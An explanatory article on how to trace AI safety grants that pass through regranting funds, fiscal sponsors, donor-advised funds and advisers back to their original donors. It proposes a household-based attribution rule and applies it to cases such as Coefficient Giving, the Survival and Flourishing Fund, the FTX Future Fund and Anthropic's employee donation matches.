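# Attributing regranted and pass-through AI safety money to its original donors

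## How AI safety money reaches projects through intermediaries

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Philanthropy pays for much of it. A good part of that money reaches the people who do the work through a fund, a charity or an online platform, and sometimes through two or three of these intermediaries in turn. Each transfer can leave its own public record of a grant. Anyone who wants to know how much money the field receives, or how heavily it depends on a few rich people, has to work from those records, which are easy to misread.

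In a hypothetical case, a foundation gives $100 to a regranting fund, an organisation that collects money from donors and hands it out in small grants. The fund gives the $100 to a researcher, who does $100 worth of work. The foundation and the fund each publish the grant they made.

| Payer (invented) | Payee | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Regranting fund | $100 |
| Regranting fund | Researcher | $100 |
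| Sum of published grants | | $200 |

Both bodies have reported their grants accurately, but adding up the published grants gives $200 of AI safety "funding", even though one foundation gave $100 and one researcher received it. If the money also passes through a second fund, the total rises to $300, with no more research done. Adding both a grant to an intermediary and the grants that the intermediary makes from it is called double counting.

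Real chains are less tidy because intermediaries have costs. Manifund, a platform that runs a regranting programme, asks donors to contribute 5% to its operating budget. If the invented fund kept $5 of the $100, the researcher would get $95 and the published grants would add up to $195, which is harder to recognise as the same money counted twice.

### The basic terms

The original donor is the person or organization at which the analyst, following a stated rule, stops tracing a dollar backwards. In the invented case, that is the foundation, unless the rule is to continue to the family that endowed it. A real example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the sole funder of the $34.33 million in grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

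An intermediary is any organisation that receives money for AI safety and passes it on to others. The research organisation FAR.AI is one example. According to its *Grantmaking*, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for FAR.AI's own grants to researchers at Berkeley, ETH Zurich and other universities.

Intermediaries either regrant money or pass it through. In regranting, the intermediary, or a person it appoints, chooses the recipient. In August 2023, for instance, four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a new research group. In pass-through, the donor has already chosen the recipient, and the intermediary passes the money on. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $90,000 from Tallinn and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for AI Safety Camp, a training programme. The listed payee is Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor,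 which is a registered charity that receives and administers money for projects without charitable status of their own. Ashgro is the payee for five projects in that round, so a reader who relied on the payee column alone would mistake it for a sizeable AI safety organisation.

A pooled fund, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), mixes money from several donors before granting it. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, but does not name the donors. Other pools are more open. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has a little over $10 million, and its published backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Tallinn. However, the list of backers does not show how much each contributed to any one grant.

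### The main bodies and where their money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, when it said its new name reflected that it now advised several major donors rather than working mainly with one (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, over $200 million came from other donors.

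Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Some commitments run for several years, so the 2026 total is not the amount that projects will spend that year. Recent examples include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

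The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works quite differently. It describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. In the 2025 round, twelve assessors estimated how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn specified in the same way how far he wanted to defer to each assessor. Software combined the two sets of judgements into grant amounts, which he could still adjust. For the 2026 main round, SFF expects donors to pay out $63.64 million, and Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a source. Not all of this is AI safety money, since the same round supports longevity research and a conference on category theory. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn.

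SFF's method of allocation also drives a newer platform. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a quarterly round open to anyone giving away $100,000 or more a year, in which funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round is worth adding up:

| Funder | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn (if others put up $10 million) | $10 million |
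| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
| Two named individuals | about $0.3 million together |

The total is roughly $24.3 million. About $4 million would come from bodies that are themselves intermediaries, and another $5 million has no publicly named donor. An analyst would have to trace more than a third of the money further to identify the original donors for this round.

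The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until its managers decided in 2026 to close it. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, counts more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. The LTFF's donors included members of the public and Open Philanthropy. In 2023 EA Funds reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial proportion of the LTFF's budget over the previous year, and would now replace its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The match was meant to make the LTFF less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it, though Open Philanthropy still supplied two of every three dollars raised under the match.

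Manifund has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023. It gives people who know the field, often researchers with other jobs, a budget to grant as they see fit. In 2025, 13 of these regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund also handles payments for other funders, including AISTOF. About $4.6 million of AISTOF's money has gone to 46 projects through Manifund, so adding AISTOF's full grant list to everything paid through Manifund would count that money twice.

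Longview Philanthropy mainly advises donors, recommending grants that they pay for with their own money. It serves people who give more than $1 million a year, and Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* offers them a choice between paying the recommended organisations directly and paying into a fund that Longview manages. Clients who pay directly may use a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants), as Longview's *Grantmaking* describes, and Longview then need not appear in the chain of payments. When clients pay into the Longview fund instead, that fund is listed as the payer of the grants. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in the nine months to September 2025 and disbursed $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations.

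### Why donors use intermediaries

The most obvious reason funders use intermediaries is grant size. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that a first cheque of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants so small. Coefficient Giving is moving toward larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it says staff time is the main limit on its growth. One large grant to a regranting body takes far less staff time than a hundred small ones.

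Speed is a less clear-cut advantage, since some intermediaries are quick and others are not. Manifund presents regranting as fast and low-friction, and AISTOF's stated purpose is to catch opportunities as they arise. But Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Lightcone Commons takes about two months from its application deadline to its recommendations, though it offers separate budgets for grantors who need to act immediately.

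Many donors also want somebody else's judgement. The LTFF relied largely on grantmakers who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), by its departing manager, defends this practice, arguing that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views of the field. Manifund similarly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker knows only so many people and subjects. Its best example is Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund estimates that its $143,000 grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which would exceed the $5.2 million budget of all its regranting so far. The calculation uses a later grant to value an earlier one, as if the earlier grant had bought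 shares, and it comes from a fundraising appeal built around the programme's successes, so it is poor evidence about the average regrant. It is decent evidence that regrantors sometimes fund projects early, though Apollo Research, another success on Manifund's list, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

A large donor may fund an intermediary because it wants some grant decisions to differ from its own. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, explaining the 2023 match for EA Funds, wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage other grantmaking projects as a guard against its own blind spots. In such a case, the intermediary chooses which projects receive the donor's money.

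Donors also use intermediaries for legal reasons. Some donors can make only charitable grants, but much AI safety work is done by companies or individuals rather than registered charities. *Lightcone Commons* handles this with two legal entities. A nonprofit takes donations and makes charitable grants, with fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies, and a company signs contracts with recipients that are not charities. The intermediary takes on the legal difficulty, which can be considerable. The LTFF's manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that unusual grants, including some to individuals and for-profit companies, had taken disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. The manager admitted narrowing the range of grants under consideration as a result.

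### How much money, and whose

A tally of AI safety grants can have the right total but the wrong donor, or the right donor but the wrong total. In the invented $100 example, if an analyst deletes the foundation's grant to the fund and keeps the fund's grant to the researcher, the total is correct, but all of it is credited to a fund that had no money of its own. If the analyst instead keeps both records and credits both to the foundation, the donor is correct, but the total is $200.

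Mistakes about whose money it is matter most to people who worry that the field depends on too few donors. Moskovitz is a source of money for Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is a source for SFF, Lightcone Commons and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. A list by organisation would show four separate funders, making the field look less reliant on these two men than it is. Some intermediaries, however, pool money from many people. More than 2,000 people gave to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a small pooled fund that Longview is now closing, so tracing its $3.5 million of grants back to them would replace one funder on the list with thousands.

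## Choosing where the trail stops: who counts as the original donor

When Coefficient Giving recommends a grant to Redwood Research, an analyst could list any of four names as the donor. Coefficient Giving chose the grant. Good Ventures, the foundation it works with most closely, probably paid for it. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied the foundation's money, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Each name is right for some purpose, but a tally has to use the same kind of name throughout, because a grant credited to an adviser isn't comparable with one credited to a billionaire.

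### Four places to stop

The choice can matter a lot even when everybody agrees about the payments. In an invented case, a field receives $100. A married couple's foundation pays $40 and their donor-advised fund pays $20, both on the same adviser's recommendation. Another of the adviser's clients, who made a fortune in shipping, pays $15. A donor with no link to any of them pays the remaining $25. The couple and this last donor got rich from AI companies.

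| Where the trail stops | Largest name on the list (invented) | Share of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending organisation | The adviser | 75% |
| Payer | The couple's foundation | 40% |
| Household | The couple | 60% |
| Source of wealth | AI companies | 85% |

Stopping at the recommending organisation suits someone who wants to know whose judgement shapes the field, because bad advice can affect all of an adviser's clients at once. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2025), admitted that the organisation had committed only about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and should have expanded sooner. Coefficient Giving recalls this slow start in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and welcomes AISTOF's having already made some independent grants in the area. However, an adviser's name doesn't show whose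 money it was, and it is sometimes the only name a grantee publishes. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient Giving as contributing $22.7 million in October 2026.

The payer is usually the easiest name to verify, and official statistics tend to trace the money no further. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* credit the Good Ventures Foundation, not its adviser, with $203.4 million for international development in 2024. But one household can pay through several bodies, and databases do not always use the payer's name. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that Good Ventures also funds, explains that in 2017 it began naming Open Philanthropy instead of Good Ventures as the source of many grants it recommended. A chart built from those labels would show one large funder declining in 2017 and another appearing, even though most of the money came from the same couple's fortune.

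Stopping at the household, meaning a person or a couple who give together, avoids that problem. It also matches how some donors talk. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna describes the outside money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 as coming from "donors beyond Dustin and me". However, the household cannot always be identified, because a donor-advised fund need not reveal who recommended a grant and some large donors insist on anonymity.

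The source of wealth matters most to anyone worried about a crash. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to the field's funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. This is an informed guess by Manifund's founder, not a portfolio analysis. New money will probably increase the field's exposure to AI. Stan (2026) tied the next wave of funding to AI companies' stock market listings in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, and Anthropic has since listed. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety.

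Those seven people also show why the source of wealth is a poor definition of a donor. They could disagree about every grant, and one could stop giving while the other six continued. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because Moskovitz's wealth comes from Facebook, the software company Asana and investments such as an early stake in Anthropic, and no record can show which of these a particular grant dollar came from.

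### A default rule

The household is the best default because most people who ask how concentrated AI safety funding is want to know how much money would disappear if one party lost interest. A list of payers can understate that amount by splitting one couple's giving among a foundation, a donor-advised fund and a company, while a list of advisers can overstate it by combining clients who could each stop giving independently.

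The household rule needs some additions, because not all money comes from a household that still has a say in it. A workable version has four parts:

1. Trace money back through any organisation that needs a continuing supply of gifts to make its grants.
2. Treat a foundation or an account as the person or couple who controls it.
3. Stop at an institution if it spends its own money and no outside donor controls it. This covers governments, companies with outside shareholders, and charities living off an endowment whose giver has no further say.
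4. If the records run out before reaching any of these, enter the money as unattributed.

The rule concerns whose money it was. Whether an intermediary was really free to choose the recipient is a separate question with its own legal tests. The analyst should therefore record the recommender, the payer and the source of wealth in separate columns beside the original donor. This adds little work per grant, and anyone who prefers a different stopping point can redo the tally without collecting the payments again.

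### Coefficient Giving and the donors behind it

Coefficient Giving is the most important test of the rule because of its size, and it is a complicated one. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz chose this arrangement instead of hiring staff for their own foundation. Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* confirms that the foundation has no full-time staff and relies on research by Coefficient Giving (under its old name) and GiveWell.

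Several bodies pay the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a social welfare organisation. An earlier version, from Open Philanthropy, listed Good Ventures first among the bodies that "most commonly" paid, and said that the public charity housed funds with several donors. A grant that lists the charity as payer may therefore include money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Even applicants may not know in advance whose money they are asking for, since Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals says only that Good Ventures "might" fund strong applications.

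Tuna chairs the boards of both organisations that employ most of Coefficient Giving's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both. But a seat on an adviser's board does not give anyone control over the clients' money, so these roles do not justify attributing everything Coefficient Giving recommends to the couple. If Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving, the other clients could continue, though they might have to find new advice.

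Berger put the other clients' share at about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) imply a share of roughly a fifth for 2025. Both shares cover every cause, and Coefficient Giving's published totals do not divide AI safety money by donor. The letter reports that technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's figure of $351 million for 2025 also includes security and fieldbuilding.

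Rough limits are still possible. If all $200 million of outside money in 2025 had gone to AI safety, it would have made up 57% of the $351 million. That is almost certainly far too high, since Coefficient Giving also runs multi-donor funds for lead poisoning and economic growth. Zero is too low, because its staff advise more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. A careful tally would apply the overall share of a fifth, or about $70 million, and label it a placeholder. The true share could be higher, given how actively Coefficient Giving looks for other AI safety donors, or lower, if most of the outside money went to global health. It is also unclear whether the $351 million includes grants that clients paid directly on Coefficient Giving's advice.

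The public grants database is a better guide to the original donor for older grants than for recent ones. In March 2025, Berger wrote that it generally left out money from other donors and almost totally duplicated Good Ventures' own database. Crediting Tuna and Moskovitz with the grants listed up to then should therefore produce few errors. Later entries need more care because Berger was already considering changes to the database, and by November 2025 Coefficient Giving was turning its programmes into funds that other donors could join.

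Subtracting one published total from another won't give the split between Good Ventures and outside donors either. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of the field's funders, adds up the public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds and gets about $400 million for 2025. If all of those were Good Ventures grants, the subtraction would put outside donations at minus $49 million, so the two totals evidently cover different sets of grants.

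Separating the clients' money from Good Ventures' money matters because Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff like. lukeprog, a Coefficient Giving staff member, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that staff regularly recommended such work to other donors. Coefficient Giving also reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. A tally that stops at the adviser would merge the clients' money with Good Ventures' money in the cases where the donors' independence matters most to the grantee.

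The couple's giving may become harder to follow. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman declined to name it. If this nonprofit starts funding AI safety work, a list by payer will show a new funder. Under the household rule, its grants belong with the couple's other giving if they control it, but an analyst would first have to identify the nonprofit.

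### Difficult cases

Jaan Tallinn gives money directly, through SFF, and through other programmes that use SFF's methods or their own. Under the household rule he is one donor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online survey updated in January 2025, similarly counts Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn mainly funded, within its SFF total. His direct gifts and his SFF gifts have the same source, because both would end if he stopped giving. SFF's assessors influence where the SFF money goes and may support projects he would not have picked, which is an argument for counting two sources, but that influence belongs in the recommender column. Merging separate donors is the opposite mistake, and it has become easier to make since Moskovitz joined SFF's 2026 round. An analyst who treats "SFF" and "Tallinn" as the same will credit Tallinn with Moskovitz's money.

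The FTX Future Fund raises the question of whether the money was the donor's to give. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 and went bankrupt that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers. The *Overview* estimates that the fund gave AI safety projects about $20 million from February to June 2022, or about $32 million from February to August. It excludes grants made after 1 August because grantees had to return many of the donations they received after 11 August.

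Bankman-Fried is the original donor of the remaining grants because he controlled the fund and chose to give. Some of the money may have come from FTX's customers, but they did not decide to donate it, and calling them donors would make the term useless for measurement. The tally should mark these grants as contested and subtract any money that grantees returned. The August cut-off is a sensible approximation, but it does not guarantee that grantees kept the earlier money, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate pursue some transfers made up to two years before the filing.

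The OpenAI Foundation counts as the original donor of its grants, with "OpenAI shares" in the column for source of wealth. It is a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, with no household behind it. The *bulletin* shows no AI safety grants from it in 2025 and projects $250 million in 2026, which would put it behind only Coefficient Giving and Longview. That estimate is rough because it relies on a guess about the AI safety share of the foundation's giving. The foundation had announced $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. Tracing the money further back would lead to OpenAI's early donors, including Moskovitz, but their gifts were far smaller than the stake is now and they have no say over the foundation's grants.

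OpenAI's corporate giving is harder to attribute. In December 2023 the company announced $10 million in grants for technical safety research. Under the rule, a company with outside shareholders counts as an original donor, so this money stays separate from the foundation's. However, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave the foundation the power to appoint the company's directors, so an analyst could reasonably combine the two. Anthropic will soon raise a similar problem, since it plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund while its founders and employees give separately.

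Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) strains the rule most. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and FLI is a nonprofit that works on AI risk and makes its own grants. The *Overview* values the gift at $665 million and leaves it off its chart of AI safety funding. The gift is about twice the $336 million that the same survey attributes to Open Philanthropy for AI safety over its whole history. If a tally entered the full gift under 2021, Buterin's total would be far larger than any other donor's that year, even though FLI has continued to make grants from its funds in the years since. The amount is also uncertain, because a cryptocurrency's price on the day of a gift can differ greatly from what the recipient gets by selling it.

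Under the third part of the rule, FLI is the original donor of the grants it makes today, because it does not need Buterin's continued support to make them. The LTFF's grants, by contrast, would have shrunk within a year or so if its donors had stopped giving. There is no sharp line between a regranting fund, which might spend a large gift over 18 months, and an endowed foundation, which might take 20 years, so any tally needs a stated cut-off, perhaps two or three years. A historian who wants to know whose generosity made FLI's grants possible should name Buterin instead. FLI's fellowships in Buterin's name don't settle who the original donor is, because the name does not show which money pays for a particular fellow.

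Government money is simpler to attribute. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Taxpayers did not individually choose to support AI safety, so the trail for the other $15 million stops at the federal government, with NSF as the payer. The $5 million traces back to whoever funded Open Philanthropy's contribution, most likely Tuna and Moskovitz. Crediting all $20 million to the government overstates public funding by a third. The *Overview* notes Open Philanthropy's contribution but lists the programme at its full $10 million a year in its summary of other funding, so adding Open Philanthropy's grants to that summary could count the $5 million twice.

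### The objection that every stopping point is arbitrary

A sceptic could reply that all this only makes an arbitrary choice look rigorous. Moskovitz's money came from Facebook's shareholders and advertisers, theirs came from their own customers, and so on without end. Someone can stop at the source of wealth to make the field look dangerously dependent on AI companies, or at the payer to make it look diverse.

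The sceptic is right that payment records don't determine where the analyst should stop, but the purpose of the tally narrows the choice. Facebook's advertisers bought advertising and had no say in whether the money went to AI safety, so listing them would not help a grantee judge how secure its funding is. It is reasonable to stop at the household or the independent institution because, as the analyst traces the money back, each is the last party that could have decided not to give.

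Analysts can choose a rule to suit their conclusion. To guard against this, they should write the rule down before calculating any shares, apply it to every donor, and then check how the results change under other rules. In the invented $100 case, one source provides more than half of the money if donors are counted by adviser, household or source of wealth, but not if they are counted by payer. The claim therefore doesn't rest on one convenient definition, though somebody working from a list of payers would deny it. The largest source provides 60% only when donors are counted by household, so that figure should always appear with the rule that produced it.

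Three variations matter most for AI safety. An analyst should credit all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money to Tuna and Moskovitz, then recalculate with a fifth of it credited to other donors. The analyst should also credit FLI's grants first to FLI and then to Buterin, and count OpenAI and its foundation first separately and then together. The Coefficient Giving variation will probably change the shares most in years when Coefficient Giving's money dominates the total. If a conclusion about concentration holds in every version, the sceptic's objection does not undermine it. If the conclusion changes, the analyst should publish the range of results and say which choice caused the change.

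## Sorting fiscal sponsors, donor-advised funds, advisers and regranting funds

To apply the household rule, an analyst has to trace a project's money back to its donor through any organisations in between. How to do that depends on what each organisation did.

There is no standard classification. *Bridging the Gap* (Yang, Grundhoefer and Smith Arrillaga, 2024), a study of grantees' experiences, defines intermediaries as organisations that distribute money on behalf of other institutional funders, but notes that no definition is universally accepted. Its definition leaves out donor-advised fund providers and would also leave out a fund whose donors are all individuals. Both are common in AI safety. About half of the 24 intermediaries in the study's data both regranted for donors and raised money more broadly for their own grantmaking, so it makes more sense to classify programmes than organisations.

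### Three questions about each programme

The analyst should ask the same questions about every programme:

1. Who chose the recipient?
2. Who legally owned the money between the donor and the recipient?
3. Did the money mix with other donors' money before anyone chose the recipient?

| Class | Who chose | Owner in between | Mixed? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Client, on advice | Client | No | Enter the client's payment, with the adviser as recommender |
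| Donor-advised fund | Donor | Charity holding the account | Usually not | Credit the account's donor, or enter as unattributed |
| Fiscal sponsor or payment service | Donor | Sponsor | No | Credit the donor and name the project as recipient |
| Regranting for one donor | Intermediary | Intermediary | No | Credit the donor, with the intermediary as recommender |
| Pooled fund | Intermediary | Intermediary | Yes | Divide each grant among the fund's donors |

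Whoever picks the recipient in practice counts as having chosen it, even if someone else has the formal power to decide. A charity that holds a donor-advised fund or sponsors a project generally has the final legal say over a payment. But if the donor named the project and the charity only checked that the payment was lawful, the donor chose. One test is whether the money would have gone elsewhere if the intermediary had different preferences.

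An adviser differs from the other classes because its client still owns the money and can reject a recommendation any time before payment. SFF's main rounds belong in the adviser class because Tallinn can change the recommended amounts before he pays.

When a fund mixes money from several sources, the analyst has to divide its grants among those sources. FAR.AI chose the recipients of the grants it made from Open Philanthropy's $12 million, but the money had a single source, so the analyst can credit all of it to whoever funded Open Philanthropy's grant. The LTFF also chose its recipients, but its grants need dividing because it mixed money from Open Philanthropy with public donations.

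Some donors restrict a gift to a subject without naming a recipient. Groundswell Fund, a US regranting charity that Yang and colleagues profile, lets funders limit their gifts to one of its funds. This is still regranting because the intermediary chooses the recipients, but the restriction affects who gets the credit. If a fund covers both biosecurity and AI safety, a donor who gave only for biosecurity should get no credit for its AI safety grants.

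An organisation can appear in more than one row of the table. Longview, for example, both advises donors and runs the Frontier AI Fund. If the records don't show which route a client's money took, the analyst should leave the classification open rather than guess from the organisation's name.

### Fiscal sponsors

Fiscal sponsorship has two common forms, which leave different records. In the form US lawyers often call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the staff, signs the contracts and spends the donor's grant as its own money. In Model C, the project is legally separate, such as a company or an independent researcher. The sponsor receives the donation and makes a grant to the project, usually after deducting a fee.

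Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 to a project whose sponsor charges 7%:

| Published grants (invented) | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation to sponsor | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sponsor to project | none | $93,000 |
| Sum | $100,000 | $193,000 |

Model C creates a risk of double counting. An analyst might try to avoid this by deleting every grant to a sponsor and keeping only the grants that sponsors make, but that would drop Model A projects altogether. The grant to the sponsor is the only grant record for a Model A project, because the sponsor's later spending appears as salaries and rent.

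SFF names both AI Safety Camp and its payee, Ashgro, so the analyst can enter the camp as the recipient whichever form of sponsorship Ashgro uses. To find out whether a second record of the money exists, the analyst would need the sponsorship agreement or Ashgro's tax return. If the return lists a grant to the project, that would suggest Model C. Not finding one would be weaker evidence against Model C, because US charities' returns don't name individual recipients.

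A project housed inside a charity can itself be an intermediary. The LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a donor's records might show a gift to the Centre even though the LTFF decided how to spend it. The analyst should replace the charity's name with the fund's and then treat the fund as a pooled fund.

Some organisations handle payments for funders that have already chosen their grantees. Scott Alexander, the blogger who runs ACX Grants, wrote after its first round in 2021 that "Sending money is terrible", and he had Manifund handle the payouts for later rounds. Those grants should be attributed to whoever funded ACX Grants, not to Manifund.

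### Donor-advised funds

The US Internal Revenue Service's *Notice 2017-73* defines a donor-advised fund as an account that a charity owns and controls, that it identifies separately by the contributions of one or more donors, and over which a donor or the donor's appointee expects to give advice. Donors can deduct their contributions from taxable income only if the charity confirms in writing that it has exclusive legal control of the assets.

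The donor's name disappears because the charity that holds a donor-advised fund legally owns the money and appears as the payer. Its tax return lists grants from all its accounts together without linking them to donors. The recipient may still know who recommended the grant, since the charity can name the donor in its grant letter, so asking the recipient is often more productive than searching public records. If nobody will identify the donor, the money is counted as unattributed, because crediting the charity would make a financial services provider look like a major supporter of AI safety.

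The analyst should count money in a donor-advised fund as AI safety money only when it leaves the account for an AI safety project. Until then, it can go to any charitable purpose, even if the donor cares about little besides AI safety. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the law doesn't require the account to pay out a minimum amount each year. A transfer to another donor-advised fund doesn't count, although the law exempts such transfers from the tax it places on some other payments.

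According to the IRS, a charity that pays a natural person from a donor-advised fund owes an excise tax on the payment. A donor who wants to use such a fund to support an independent researcher therefore often needs a fiscal sponsor as well. The gift can then move through two charities, but both are pass-throughs, and the donor who advises the fund remains the original donor.

Under US law, an account that pays only one named organisation is not a donor-advised fund. In a tally, money in such an account counts as earmarked for that organisation from the start.

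### Company matches and Anthropic's staff

Gifts from AI company employees may soon make donor-advised funds much more important to the field. Anthropic matches its staff's donations of company shares and, Pollard reports, works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. According to Canelakes, drawing on documents filed with the company's stock market prospectus, Anthropic gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge. About half of the staff take part.

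In a hypothetical case, an Anthropic employee gives $100 of shares to a donor-advised fund, Anthropic adds $300, and the fund later grants the whole $400 to a safety laboratory on the employee's advice. The $300 came from the company's shares, which counts against crediting all $400 to the employee, even though the employee chose the laboratory and received the match as a benefit of the job. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports a large non-cash expense in the company's accounts related to its charitable giving and describes it as a cost to shareholders. Anthropic can also reduce future matches, as its lower rate for newer staff suggests.

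The better default is to credit the employee with $100 and the company with $300, and to name the employee as recommender of the full $400. This follows the rule that a company with outside shareholders is an original donor. A grantee can also see from this split how much similar money might disappear if the company stopped matching.

Whether matching donations are credited to Anthropic or to its employees could greatly change measured concentration. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. If the matches are credited to Anthropic, it would be the original donor of 70% of the combined $76 billion. If they are credited to employees, the whole sum would be spread over roughly 2,650 people, assuming half of the 5,300 employees Pollard mentions take part. A tally should report both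 versions.

None of these billions should be counted as AI safety grants yet. The pledge total is an outside estimate, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and there is no public breakdown by cause. According to Pollard, global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for the same money. The co-founders' separate pledge is even less certain, since the prospectus describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

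Some Anthropic shares already belong to charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports two agreements that irrevocably give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes attached to charities' shares. Those votes concern the company, not the charities' grants, so holding them does not make Amodei the donor of those grants.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund should be treated differently from the employees' accounts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned company, which Anthropic chose over a charity so that it could give in different ways. Canelakes reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund. That transfer is not a grant, because the shares never left Anthropic's ownership. If the fund later pays for AI safety work, the analyst should add those payments to Anthropic's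 matches under a single donor.

### Advisers and "money moved"

Advisers often publish a total for the money they have "moved" or "directed". That money belongs to their clients. In an invented case, a client follows an adviser's recommendation and gives $1 million to a laboratory from a donor-advised fund. The same $1 million can appear in four places:

| Record (invented) | Name attached to the $1 million |
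|---|---|
| Adviser's annual total | Adviser |
| Client's public list of gifts | Client |
| Account provider's tax return | Account provider |
| Laboratory's list of funders | Adviser |

The first three lists add up to $3 million. The client is the original donor, the adviser belongs in the recommender column, and the account provider is the payer.

The laboratory's list is most likely to mislead an analyst who starts from grantees' websites. Manifund, for instance, names Longview among the "funders" of Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems and has raised more than $2 million. The money could have come from a client acting on Longview's advice or from one of Longview's own funds. Until Longview or Eleos clarifies which, the analyst should record Longview as the recommender and leave the original donor blank.

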